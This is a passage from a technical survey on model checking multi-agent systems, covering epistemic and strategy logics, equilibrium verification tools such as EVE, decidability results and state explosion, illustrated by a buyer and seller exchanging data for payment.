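Memory also makes the check much harder, because histories can grow without limit. A checker can avoid storing them by tracking the set of states the agent considers possible, an approach that *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018) extends to agents whose ability to observe changes. But a model with only 20 states has over a million such sets. Nested knowledge requires sets built from these sets, and each switch to a different agent can increase the work exponentially. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*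 (2026) therefore studies formulas in which nested knowledge always belongs to the same agent, which include K(seller, paid) but not K(buyer, K(seller, paid)). *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) notes that checking what agents can achieve, as opposed to what they know, is undecidable when agents have perfect recall and imperfect information.

Checking common knowledge is slow even without perfect recall. In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) used MCK to check protocols in which agents agree on a value even though some of them may crash. The agents remembered only the time and their current observation. For a simple protocol with at most one crash, the check took 0.15 seconds with three agents, 6 seconds with five and 73 seconds with six. With six agents and two possible crashes,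 it exceeded the ten-minute limit. When each agent also counted the messages it received, even five agents were too many. The NetBill experiments reached 45 agents, but in these consensus protocols every agent sends messages to every other agent.

These checks showed that three agents, two or more of which might crash, could safely decide a round earlier than the textbook rule allows. MCK can also derive a policy from a statement about knowledge. An engineer could write "deliver once you know that the buyer has paid", and MCK would compute a test that the seller can carry out. In the four-state model, that test is whether the notice has arrived.

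### Finding conditions that the debtor never observes

An engineer can use the same tools before deployment to find commitments whose debtor could never tell that they had been triggered. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives a formula for whether an observer will always detect a hidden fault. With the debtor i as the observer and the antecedent ψ in place of the fault, it becomes

AG(ψ → AF K(i, P ψ))

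where P means "at some time up to now". In words, whenever the condition comes true, the debtor eventually knows that it did. For the antecedent "paid", the formula holds only under the fairness assumption.

For some conditions, one agent can't tell whether they were met, however the channel behaves. Suppose the seller promises to refund half the price if the buyer deletes the data within a month. The seller sees payments and messages but not the buyer's disk. For every run in which the buyer deletes the data, there is another in which it secretly keeps a copy and everything looks the same to the seller. A message from the buyer saying "I have deleted it" doesn't help if the buyer could also send it after keeping a copy. The parties could instead make the refund depend on something the seller does observe, such as a certificate from an auditor.

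Deadlines need a stricter test, because eventual knowledge may come too late. Bollig describes systems in which the observer always detects a fault eventually but may have to wait arbitrarily long. The seller may also have to wait arbitrarily long under the fairness assumption, so a deadline counted from the payment could pass before the seller knows it owes anything.

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If the debtor cannot know the condition even with perfect recall, no policy using the same observations can reliably detect it. A pass is informative only if the engineer correctly listed what the debtor observes and the debtor draws the right conclusion from it. An agent built on a language model might have the notice in a long conversation and still act as if it weren't there.

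The engineer should also check whether the creditor can detect a violation. If the commitment depends on the seller receiving the notice rather than on payment, the seller always knows when it owes the data, but the buyer may not. If the seller receives the notice and keeps the money without delivering, the buyer cannot tell whether the seller broke its commitment or never received the notice. An acknowledgement would show that the notice arrived, but a seller whose policy is to cheat would not send one.

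## Checking whether agents can and will keep their commitments

A seller may know that the buyer has paid and still fail to deliver. It may be unable to deliver, because success also depends on the channel or on another agent, or it may be able to but prefer to keep the money. Logics of strategy describe what agents can bring about. To work out what agents will do, researchers add game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

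### What a group of agents can force

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman designed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to express what a group of agents can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true in a state if the agents in group A have strategies that eventually make φ true, whatever the other agents do. Likewise, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true if they have strategies that keep φ true always. A strategy is a function that gives an action for each possible history of the system.

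In the buyer and seller example, if the channel is treated as an agent and the seller can choose in s2 between delivering and keeping the money, the group needed to force delivery shrinks as the sale proceeds. In s0 the buyer, the channel and the seller are all needed, since any one of them can block the sale. In s1 the buyer has paid and resends its notice automatically, so the channel and the seller are enough. In s2 the seller can deliver whatever the others do, so ⟨⟨seller⟩⟩F delivered is true.

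The CTL operators EF and AF are the two ends of this scale. EF φ means that all the agents together can bring about φ, and AF φ means that φ comes about even if they all try to prevent it.

A strategy can exist mathematically but be too complicated for any agent to run. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) describes "natural strategies", ordered lists of rules whose total size the engineer can limit. The honest seller needs only two rules: if it knows that the notice has arrived, it delivers; otherwise, it waits.

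### Giving strategies names

ATL has no names for strategies, so it cannot express that one particular policy of the seller's works against one particular policy of the buyer's. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced a strategy logic for two players who take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended it to any number of agents acting at once. Their version adds three operators to temporal formulas about a single path:

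- ∃x φ means that φ is true for some strategy x.
- ∀x φ means that φ is true for every strategy x.
- (a, x) φ means that φ is true when agent a follows strategy x.

The claim that the seller and the channel can force delivery becomes

∃x ∃y ∀z (seller, x)(channel, y)(buyer, z) F delivered

The formula means that the seller and the channel have strategies that together ensure the data eventually arrive, whatever strategy the buyer follows. Moving ∀z to the front gives a weaker claim, because the seller and the channel may then need different strategies for different buyer strategies. They could rely on this weaker guarantee only if they knew the buyer's strategy in advance.

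An engineer can also bind two agents to the same strategy, as when two sellers run the same software, or give one agent a new strategy partway through a run while the others keep theirs. Because of this added expressiveness, full strategy logic takes much more computation to check than ATL.

### Having a strategy without knowing which one

In the basic versions of both logics, every agent sees the whole state. Real agents do not, so an agent may have a winning strategy that it cannot use. Suppose the seller must encrypt the data with the buyer's key, which is either A or B, and a wrongly encrypted file ends the deal. Encrypting with the correct key works in either case, so a seller that cannot tell which key the buyer uses knows that it has a winning strategy, but not which one it is.

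Allowing only uniform strategies, in which an agent does the same thing in any two states it can't tell apart, doesn't fix this. "Always encrypt with A" is uniform and works in the state where the key is A, while "always encrypt with B" is also uniform and works in the other state. Under ATL, the seller therefore still counts as able to deliver a readable file in both states.

Huang and van der Meyden solve the problem by making each agent's current strategy part of the global state. In their logic a variable x can stand for a global state, and e_σ(i)(x) means that agent i is using the same strategy now as in x. This separates two claims:

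- K(seller, ⟨⟨seller⟩⟩F readable) means that some strategy works in each state the seller considers possible. This is true.
- ∃x K(seller, e_σ(seller)(x) → F readable) means that there is one strategy that the seller knows will work. This is false until the seller learns which key to use.

The same device can express what an agent could deduce if it knew another agent's policy. For example, a buyer that knows the seller is honest and remembers how long it has waited can conclude from a long silence that its notices were lost rather than ignored.

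### From ability to incentive

Checking an agent against everything the other agents could do can be too cautious. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers have to assume that all other drivers are conspiring to kill the passenger. Their best policy would be to keep the car locked in a garage. Likewise, a buyer that has to be safe against every conceivable seller can never buy anything.

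A less demanding check covers only the behaviour that makes sense given the agents' goals. The usual standard is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of one strategy for each agent such that no agent gains by switching alone. ATL cannot express this, as Malvone points out, but strategy logic can. If B is the buyer's goal and S the seller's, the formula that an equilibrium exists is

∃x ∃y (buyer, x)(seller, y) [((∃z (buyer, z) B) → B) ∧ ((∃z (seller, z) S) → S)]

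In words, there are strategies x for the buyer and y for the seller such that, if the buyer could reach its goal by switching to some strategy z while the seller kept to y, the buyer already reaches it with x. The same is true of the seller.

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) defines rational verification as deciding whether a property holds on some run, or on every run, that the agents could produce by playing a Nash equilibrium. The inputs are a model, a goal for each agent and the property to check.

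In a single sale over a reliable channel, the buyer's goal is to receive the data and the seller's goal is to receive the money. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, both reach their goals, so this is an equilibrium. The buyer paying and the seller keeping the money without delivering is also an equilibrium, because the seller has reached its goal and the buyer could not get any data from this seller by changing its policy. Delivery after payment therefore holds in some equilibria but not in all.

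The difficulty is that a seller with this goal is indifferent to delivery once it has the money. Mogavero and colleagues also define a "stability profile", in which no agent can spoil another's result while leaving its own unchanged. Requiring that as well only makes things worse in this example. The one equilibrium that survives is the one in which the seller would keep any payment and the buyer never pays. (Brice studies a related condition, under which no coalition can harm an outsider without harming one of its own members, and argues that it suits protocols among agents that do not trust each other.)

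### The EVE tool

Gutierrez and colleagues built the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE) to answer such questions automatically. The engineer describes each agent by its variables and the rules for changing them, and writes the goals and the property in linear temporal logic, which describes single paths. EVE then

1. turns each goal into an automaton that tracks progress towards it, and combines these automata with the model;
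2. picks a set of agents as the possible winners and, for each loser, finds the states from which all the other agents together could keep that loser from its goal;
3. discards the other states and searches the rest for an endless path on which every winner reaches its goal;
4. tries another set of winners if there is no such path.

A path that survives this search is the outcome of an equilibrium, because the winners have no reason to switch and the other agents would together punish any loser that did. In the single sale, if the seller is the only winner, the path on which it keeps the money survives, because the seller can always withhold the data.

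One set of experiments used a gossip protocol, in which servers alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates. Each server's goal is to keep exchanging updates forever. The tool EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium at least one server keeps returning to its clients. The table shows how many seconds three tools took to check whether a property holds in some equilibrium, with a two-hour limit.

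| Servers | States | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 0.24 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.43 | 27 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 | 548 | 3,258 |
| 5 | 32 | 36 | over the limit | over the limit |
| 6 | 64 | 634 | over the limit | over the limit |
| 7 | 128 | over the limit | over the limit | over the limit |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other tools, which cannot directly check a property of equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore added two agents to the games given to those tools. Both agents are satisfied if the property holds. If it does not, one wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so there is no equilibrium. When the tools only had to check whether any equilibrium exists, EVE took 203 seconds with seven servers and PRALINE took 5,156.

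These models are very small, with only 256 states for eight servers, yet EVE needed 78 minutes to establish that an equilibrium exists. MCMAS+ handled a NetBill model with 10¹⁶ states, though for a much easier kind of question. EVE was faster on a voting protocol for access to shared data, taking less than 13 minutes per question with eight agents. Most of the running time goes into translating the goals and the model, so simpler goals reduce it considerably.

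In another experiment, EVE found an equilibrium in a three-player game, while PRALINE and MCMAS reported that there was none. The results differed because PRALINE and MCMAS let an agent's choice depend only on the states the system has visited, whereas EVE also lets it depend on what each agent did. The agents have to punish whoever deviated, and the states alone may not reveal who that was. An engineer who reports that "no equilibrium exists" should therefore also report what the agents were allowed to observe.

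EVE assumes that every agent sees everything, that strategies involve no randomness, and that each goal is either met or not. Other researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) surveys tools that handle both chance and equilibria. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) covers probabilistic games that end after a fixed time, which always have an equilibrium.

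### The sale in numbers

Goals that are either met or missed cannot represent the seller's cost of delivery. Suppose the data are worth 15 to the buyer, the price is 10, and delivery costs the seller 6. If both keep the deal, the buyer gains 15 − 10 = 5 and the seller gains 10 − 6 = 4. If the seller takes the money and delivers nothing, the buyer loses 10 and the seller gains 10.

| Buyer | Seller, if paid | Payoffs (buyer, seller) | Equilibrium with yes-or-no goals? | Equilibrium with payoffs? |
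| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pays | delivers | 5, 4 | yes | no, the seller would switch |
| pays | keeps the money | −10, 10 | yes | no, the buyer would switch |
| does not pay | would deliver | 0, 0 | no | no, the buyer would switch |
| does not pay | would keep the money | 0, 0 | yes | yes |

When payoffs are included, a single exchange fails. The seller would gain 6 by defaulting, and the buyer foresees this and doesn't pay, so they give up a trade that would have benefited both. An engineer could easily miss the failure, because "whenever the buyer pays, the data arrive" is true in the only equilibrium, where the buyer never pays. A weak commitment whose antecedent can never occur has the same weakness. The remedy is to also check that payment happens in some equilibrium.

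Repeated trade can change the result. Suppose the buyer pays in every round until the seller first defaults, and then never pays again. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to the seller now. It can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be no next round. A seller that always delivers gets

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4 / (1 − δ)

while a seller that defaults now gets 10 and nothing afterwards. Delivering is at least as good if 4 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10, which means δ ≥ 0.6.

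In general, the threshold is the cost of delivery divided by the price, so the buyer can make the seller more reliable by paying more. Raising the price from 10 to 12 lowers the threshold to 0.5 but cuts the buyer's gain from 5 to 3. Accidents raise the threshold. At a price of 10, if one delivery in ten gets lost and the buyer treats every loss as a default, the seller needs a δ of at least 0.67.

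The buyer's threat also has to be credible. Brice mainly studies subgame-perfect equilibria, which exclude empty threats by requiring the strategies to remain an equilibrium after any history. The buyer's threat meets this requirement because, once the seller expects no more payments and the buyer expects no more deliveries, neither gains by acting differently. But the threat is a little fragile in practice, because both would be better off resuming trade, and the seller might expect to persuade the buyer to do so.

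Even with a patient seller, honest trade is only one of many equilibria, and never trading is always another. At δ = 0.9, there is also an equilibrium in which the seller keeps the money every fourth round and the buyer tolerates it, because the buyer's gains from the other three rounds outweigh the loss. A check that requires honest trade in every equilibrium would therefore fail.

This is too strict for the buyer's owner, who can choose the buyer's policy. In Brice's version of rational verification, the engineer fixes the strategy of one agent, the "leader", and checks the property against every rational response of the others. If the buyer permanently stops paying after one default and δ is above 0.6, the seller's only rational response is to deliver every time. At exactly 0.6 the seller is indifferent, so the guarantee fails. For a firm deciding whether to deploy an agent, this is usually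 the more useful check.

Brice also points out that when a game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, every policy passes the check, because there is no rational response that could break the property. In one example, the leader is counted as guaranteed a payoff above 1 but always gets 0. Brice solves this by checking the responses that are as close to rational as the game allows. The problem does not arise in repeated trade with discounting, where equilibria always exist, though nobody had found an algorithm sure to settle every such game.

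### Turning a protocol into a game

Somebody has to construct a game before a tool can analyse it. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which the description of a protocol also describes a game. The language builds on choreographic programming, in which a programmer writes the whole interaction as one program and a compiler derives each participant's part. The compiler matches every message sent with a message received, so the participants never get stuck waiting for each other. But an ordinary choreography gives no reason why a self-interested agent would follow it.

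Pact adds choices that belong to an agent, declarations of what each agent values, and facts about the world that no agent controls. In the main example, a buyer sends a seller the title of a book, the seller chooses a price, and the buyer chooses whether to accept. The buyer values the quality of the book, which the program treats as a fact about the world.

The solver computes each side's policy by having that side simulate the other to a fixed depth. At depth zero, the buyer takes a high price as a strong sign of high quality. A seller that anticipates this asks a high price whatever the book's quality. As the depth increases, the buyer relies less on price to judge quality, and its probabilities of accepting different prices become more similar. Gopinathan and colleagues compare this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers know less about quality than sellers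 do.

The result is a prediction of how agents with certain beliefs would act if they reasoned to a certain depth. It does not establish that the policies are an equilibrium, or that anyone has an incentive to follow the protocol. Gopinathan and colleagues leave both checks to future work, along with a proof that the translation into a game is correct. The example also leaves out the problem in the data sale, because its last step is a fixed exchange of the book for the money, and the seller has no option to take the money and keep the book. A programmer who wanted to study default would have to add that option.

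### Are the goals right?

Rational verification seems to remove the need to see a rival firm's policy. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) makes a similar case for systems that mix software, robots and people. A detailed model of how each part operates may be impossible to build, so it is better to reason from the parts' goals.

But goals can be just as hard to find out. In Pact, an agent declares which things it values but not how much, because Gopinathan and colleagues think no reasonable agent would report the amounts honestly. A small error about an agent's goals can reverse the result of a check. Suppose the buyer believes delivery costs the seller 6, so it trusts any seller with a δ of at least 0.6. If the true cost is 8, the threshold should be 0.8, and a seller with a δ of 0.7 passes the buyer's check and then defaults.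 A seller that can come back under a new name has no reason to deliver at any δ.

Even when the goals are known, the engineer must decide what counts as rational. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) covers both Nash equilibria and Pareto-optimal responses, where no responding agent could do better without another doing worse. If a marketplace is the leader and the buyer and seller respond, not trading is the only Nash equilibrium in the single sale, but it is not Pareto-optimal because both would gain from an honest trade. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) also defines a check based on common knowledge that every agent is rational. Two agents can have that knowledge and still misjudge each other's policies, as when the buyer expects honest trade and the seller expects none.

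Finally, an agent may not act on its owner's goals, as when the language models that Wei and colleagues tested failed to keep their promises. If a seller forgets to deliver a fraction f of the time, each payment earns the buyer 15(1 − f) − 10 on average, which is positive only if f is below one third. The buyer would gain 3.8 per payment at the lowest failure rate in those tests, 8%, but lose 4.6 at the highest, 64%, however much the seller's owner wanted to keep the buyer as a customer.

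## Which questions an algorithm can answer

The EVE tool will always find an answer given enough time, because it assumes that every agent sees the whole state. When agents see only part of the state and remember what they have seen, some questions about their strategies become undecidable, even though the model is finite. Which questions are undecidable depends on the logic and on what the agents can see and remember.

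### The map

The table gives the computational complexity of checking a formula against a model that the engineer supplies as a complete list of states and steps. ATL* is a richer form of ATL whose goals can combine temporal operators, as in "if notices keep arriving, data keep arriving". In the one-goal fragment of strategy logic, each temporal goal has its own list of quantifiers, which supplies a strategy for every agent. Epistemic strategy logic adds operators for knowledge. "Memory" means perfect recall.

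| Logic | Full information, no memory | Full information, memory | Partial information, no memory | Partial information, memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATL | P | P | Δ₂ᴾ | undecidable |
| ATL* | PSPACE | 2ExpTime | PSPACE | undecidable |
| One-goal strategy logic | PSPACE | 2ExpTime | PSPACE | undecidable |
| Strategy logic | PSPACE | non-elementary | PSPACE | undecidable |
| Epistemic strategy logic | PSPACE | non-elementary | PSPACE | undecidable |

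For a designer, the entries mean roughly the following:

- P: the time grows polynomially, so anyone who can list the states can usually check them too.
- Δ₂ᴾ: the checker needs a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems, whose solutions are quick to confirm but may be slow to find.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory is enough, but every known algorithm may take exponential time.
- 2ExpTime: the time can reach 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, so formulas have to be short.
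- Non-elementary: no fixed number of stacked exponentials limits the time.
- Undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula.

Most of these results appear in Malvone's survey, which leaves the entry for strategy logic with full information and no memory blank. That case is PSPACE-complete. *MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) gives a PSPACE algorithm for partial information, which includes full information as a special case. The algorithm also covers knowledge, but with full information the knowledge operators add nothing, because every agent knows everything that is true. The problem is PSPACE-hard even for the one-goal fragment. In a chain of n states where a different agent picks "true" or "false" in each, a one-goal formula can encode any statement such as "for some p, for every q, p or not q", and evaluating such statements is the standard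 PSPACE-complete problem.

(Huang and van der Meyden's logic, which can name global states, is more expensive. Without memory it is PSPACE-complete if its temporal part is CTL, but EXPSPACE-complete if goals can combine temporal operators freely.)

Memory makes no difference to ATL with full information, because the best way to reach or avoid a state depends only on the current state. It does matter for ATL*, where, for example, a seller that has to notify both the bank and the buyer from the same state needs to remember which one it has already notified.

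### Why strategy logic costs so much

Mogavero and colleagues proved that strategy logic with full information is decidable by translating formulas into tree automata. A tree automaton is a finite machine that reads the infinite tree of all possible histories. Labels on the tree show which action each strategy chooses at each point. To eliminate a quantifier such as ∃x, the algorithm removes the labels for x and makes the automaton guess them, which can make the automaton exponentially larger. Nested quantifiers can repeat this growth, so an automaton of size 2 may grow to size 4, then 16, then 65,536, and then to a size with 19,729 digits.

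No algorithm can avoid this growth. Mogavero and colleagues showed that checking a formula with k alternations between "some strategy" and "every strategy" can require k stacked exponentials of memory. But the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, so the number of alternations matters more than the number of states. The equilibrium formula for the buyer and the seller has only one alternation.

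The one-goal fragment avoids the tower of exponentials. The earlier claim that the seller and the channel can force delivery, whatever the buyer does, is a one-goal formula. In such a formula, what a strategy should do after some history depends only on what the other strategies do after that same history, so the automaton can choose one action at a time instead of guessing whole strategies. The automaton's size is exponential in the size of the formula, however many alternations there are, and checking whether it accepts anything adds a second exponential. This gives 2ExpTime, the same as for ATL*, which the fragment contains. Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano (2015), in *Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications*, turned this approach into a practical method with optimal complexity.

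The equilibrium formula is not in the fragment because it uses the same strategies in several goals. To determine whether the seller would gain by switching strategies, the checker has to compare the actual run with the runs that switching would have produced, so a good choice after one history can depend on what the strategies do after another.

### Two allies with different views

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman announced that ATL is undecidable with partial information and perfect recall, based on an unpublished argument by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea published the first full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). They showed that an algorithm for this problem could determine whether any given Turing machine halts, which Turing had proved impossible. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves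 along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules.

For each Turing machine, Dima and Ţiplea construct a finite game between two allies, A and B, and an adversary that sees everything. The allies try to avoid an error state forever. The formula ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩G ok is true if and only if the machine never halts when it starts on a blank tape.

A finite game cannot store an unlimited tape, so the construction spreads the tape over different possible runs. The adversary's choices create a run for the left border of the tape, one for cell 1, one for the link between cells 1 and 2, one for cell 2, and so on. Each run stores the contents of only one cell or link. After n steps there are up to n + 1 possible runs, so the tape can keep growing.

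A gets a signal whenever the adversary passes a point where a cell can begin, and B gets one whenever it passes a point where a link can begin. Both remember their signals but see nothing else. A has received the same signals in cell 1 as in link 1, which lies to its right, so it cannot tell them apart. B cannot tell link 1 from cell 2. This pattern continues along the whole tape, and it allows the head to move:

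| Time | Cell 1 | Link 1 | Cell 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t | symbol a, head in state q | empty | symbol b |
| t + 1 | symbol a′ | "moving right in state q′" | symbol b |
| t + 2 | symbol a′ | empty | symbol b, head in state q′ |

At time t, A must carry out the machine's rule in cell 1, because anything else leads to the error state. Since A cannot tell cell 1 from link 1, it acts the same way in link 1, which records the move there. At time t + 1, B must repeat the action in the link to avoid an error, so it does the same in cell 2, and the head arrives there. For moves to the left, A and B swap roles.

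If the machine halts, A has no safe action in the cell under the head. If it never halts, A and B can each simulate it and always know what to do. These strategies are ordinary computations, so Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability to what the agents can observe. The proof relies on the rule that an agent must act the same way in runs it cannot tell apart. This rule is a hyperproperty, meaning a condition on several runs at once, and *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) establishes the first formal connection between hyperproperties and imperfect information in strategy logic.

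This proof needs two cooperating agents that observe different things. Most commitments have a single debtor, and an algorithm can decide whether one agent can reach its goal against all the others, even with partial information and perfect recall. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) credits John Reif with proving that this problem is ExpTime-complete. But if a seller divides the work between a billing agent that sees payments but not stock and a delivery agent that sees stock but not payments, no general algorithm can decide whether the two can ensure that every paid order arrives.

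Checking claims about what agents know can also be intractable or undecidable, even when the claims don't involve strategies. With perfect recall, checking what individual agents know over time is decidable but non-elementary, and adding common knowledge makes it undecidable. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) considers what agents know about each other's strategies. It proves that checking is decidable for its basic logic but leaves open whether it stays decidable when common knowledge is added.

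### Giving up memory

If agents choose their actions using only their current local state, each has finitely many strategies and a checker can try them all. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard algorithm for ATL:

1. Guess a strategy for the group that does the same thing in any two states that look the same.
2. Delete every step that the strategy would never take.
3. Use ordinary CTL model checking to test whether the goal is true on all remaining paths.

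If the seller in the four-state model can either deliver or keep the money in s2, it has only two strategies. If a checker guesses "deliver" and deletes the other step, every path from s2 in the remaining model reaches delivery. A seller with 20 distinguishable situations and three actions in each would have about 3.5 billion strategies. Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, note that there are usually far more strategies than states, and that a checker cannot easily build a strategy step by step as it can with full information.

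Experiments by Čermák and colleagues show that quantifying over strategies can make checking much slower. They used the tool MCMAS-SLK to check a protocol by which 17 diners find out whether one of them paid for dinner without learning who. The model had 9.4 million reachable states, and the check took 768 seconds when the formula quantified over strategies and 0.13 seconds when it did not. The tool also produced a fair way for two agents to divide a cake of size 2, where fair meant that every Nash equilibrium gave each agent an equal share. It failed with a cake of size 3, although the model had only 29 reachable states, because it needed 105 yes-or-no variables, most of them to represent strategies.

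The worst case is much harder if the engineer supplies a compact description of the agents instead of a list of states. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) proved that checking ATL and ATL* without memory is then P^NEXP-complete, correcting an earlier claim that it was NEXP-complete. The checker needs polynomially many calls to a solver for problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. For example, a strategy for an agent that observes 40 yes-or-no variables may need a trillion entries. For strategy logic, with or without knowledge, they found an even larger class, AEXP(poly), in which the solver can alternate between "some" and "every" while handling exponentially large objects. Checking commitment logics, by contrast, is only PSPACE-complete for compact descriptions.

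Their results also show that checking is harder when the seller must know which strategy works. Suppose the seller has to encrypt the data with the right one of two keys in the next step. With a compact model, checking whether some strategy would work from the actual state is PSPACE-complete. Requiring the same strategy to work in every state the seller considers possible raises the complexity to P^NEXP, even for a single step.

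Giving up memory carries a risk for commitments that complexity tables do not show, because memoryless strategy logic also restricts the opponents. Suppose a model returns to the same state after every sale. A memoryless seller in this model either always delivers or never does, so a checker would confirm that a seller that delivers the first order will deliver them all. A real seller could deliver the first order to gain trust, then take payment for the second without delivering it. ATL does not have this problem, because it leaves the agents outside the group unrestricted. He and colleagues also define a strategy logic that can leave chosen agents unrestricted, with the same complexity.

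An engineer can restore a limited amount of memory by adding variables to an agent's local state. The buyer that stops paying after one default needs only a single yes-or-no variable, though each such variable can double the number of states. An engineer can also use natural strategies with rules that can refer to the past, such as "if the seller has ever defaulted, do not pay". Malvone reports that checking ATL with such rule lists is PSPACE-complete, even with partial information. In both cases, if the checker finds no strategy, one that uses more memory might still exist.

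### Making actions public

An algorithm can still check agents with perfect recall if they see each other's actions. *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking ATL* with knowledge is then 2ExpTime-complete, the same as for ATL* with full information. The agents may start with private information, such as the cards in a player's hand. Formally, if two states look the same to an agent and the agents act differently in them, the resulting states must look different to that agent.

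Under this condition, two histories that look the same to an agent contain the same actions and can differ only in their starting states. With ten possible starting states, an agent never has more than ten histories to distinguish, however long the run lasts. The Turing machine construction fails here because it depends on adversary choices that A and B cannot see.

*Verification of multi-agent systems with public actions against strategy logic* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2020) extended decidability to strategy logic, so designers can also ask about Nash equilibria. The result would apply to an open auction, where bidders know only their own valuations but everyone hears every bid. It does not apply to the buyer and the seller, because neither sees the channel lose a notice.

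Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) proved in *Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions* that epistemic strategy logic remains decidable with some private actions, provided that all actions are public after some fixed time. The complexity is still a tower of exponentials that grows with the formula. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* gives a decidability result for systems in which processes share data privately, which could help to analyse collusion.

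### Ordering agents by what they see

The problem is also decidable if the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the agents below it see. In the Turing machine construction, the head can travel along the tape because one pair of neighbouring runs looks the same to A and the next pair looks the same to B. If B saw everything A sees, any two runs that look the same to B would also look the same to A, and the head could never get beyond the runs that look the same to A as the first one.

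Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) proved in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that decidability results for games of this kind carry over to ATL\*. Berthon and colleagues (2020) attached an observation to each strategy quantifier in strategy logic. Checking is decidable if observations only become more detailed from outer quantifiers to inner ones, a condition that a program can confirm in linear time. The complexity still rises by one exponential for each level of a measure similar to the number of alternations. They also showed that it is decidable whether a game with ranked information has a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

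The buyer sees the payment and the delivery, while the seller sees the notice and the delivery, so neither sees everything the other does. A bank could fix this by letting the seller read the payment record, since the seller would then see all three facts. But if the buyer has a secret of its own, such as how much the data are worth to it, the two again can't be ranked by what they see.

### Which restriction a contract between two companies can meet

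Rival companies are unlikely to accept a ranking, because one of them would have to reveal everything its agent sees. A ranking is more realistic inside a single company, where a supervising agent can read the logs of the agents below it. Every real program has limited memory, but this helps little if the memory is large. For example, an agent that stores a conversation of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be in about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different states.

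The most realistic restriction is that agents negotiate privately but perform publicly. The buyer and the seller could bargain privately, sign, and then send every payment, delivery and cancellation through a marketplace log that both can read. If the designer only needs to check what happens after signing, the model can begin at signing and treat each possible result of the negotiation as a starting state. All actions in the model are then public, so the complexity for ATL* falls to 2ExpTime. The seller's cost of delivery can remain secret because it is also part of the starting state.

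Secret events after signing are harder to include. If the seller's server may fail in any of the next 12 months and only the seller notices, the designer can give each pattern of failures its own starting state, which multiplies the number of starting states by 4,096. This does not work for a contract with no end date. It also does not work for a promise to refund half the price if the buyer deletes the data, because the buyer decides secretly whether to keep a copy. The log must also be reliable, because the seller cannot see a payment notice lost on the way to the log, just as it cannot see one lost in the original channel.

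## The growth of the state space and ways to contain it

A shared log of public actions can make a check decidable, but the check may still be too large to run. A buyer and a seller have three yes-or-no facts between them, which allow 2³ = 8 combinations. Ten such pairs have 30 facts and 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion. Twenty pairs have 2⁶⁰ combinations, which would take a computer more than 36 years to examine at a billion per second. This exponential growth is called state explosion.

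### Possible and reachable states

Most of these combinations can never occur. Each pair reaches only four of its eight combinations, so 20 independent pairs have 4²⁰ reachable states, about 1.1 trillion. The same computer could visit them all in 18 minutes, although a plain list of them would fill about 8 terabytes. The gap between possible and reachable states is much wider in the model of the 17 diners, where Čermák and colleagues counted 1.74 × 10²⁴ possible states but only 9.44 million reachable ones, which their tool found in ten seconds.

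Ignoring unreachable states delays the explosion but does not prevent it. With 30 pairs, there are still 2⁶⁰ reachable states. An engineer who writes a compact description of the agents may not notice this growth. With full information, checking ATL takes polynomial time if the model lists every state, but He and colleagues point out that it is EXP-complete for one compact modelling language, so every algorithm takes exponential time on some inputs. Each remedy relies on some regularity in the model and fails when the model lacks it.

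### Storing sets of states as diagrams

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that determines whether a state belongs to a set. Three questions describe the reachable states of one pair:

1. Has the notice arrived? If not, go to question 2. If so, go to question 3.
2. Have the data arrived? If not, the state is in the set. If so, it is not.
3. Has the buyer paid? If so, the state is in the set. If not, it is not.

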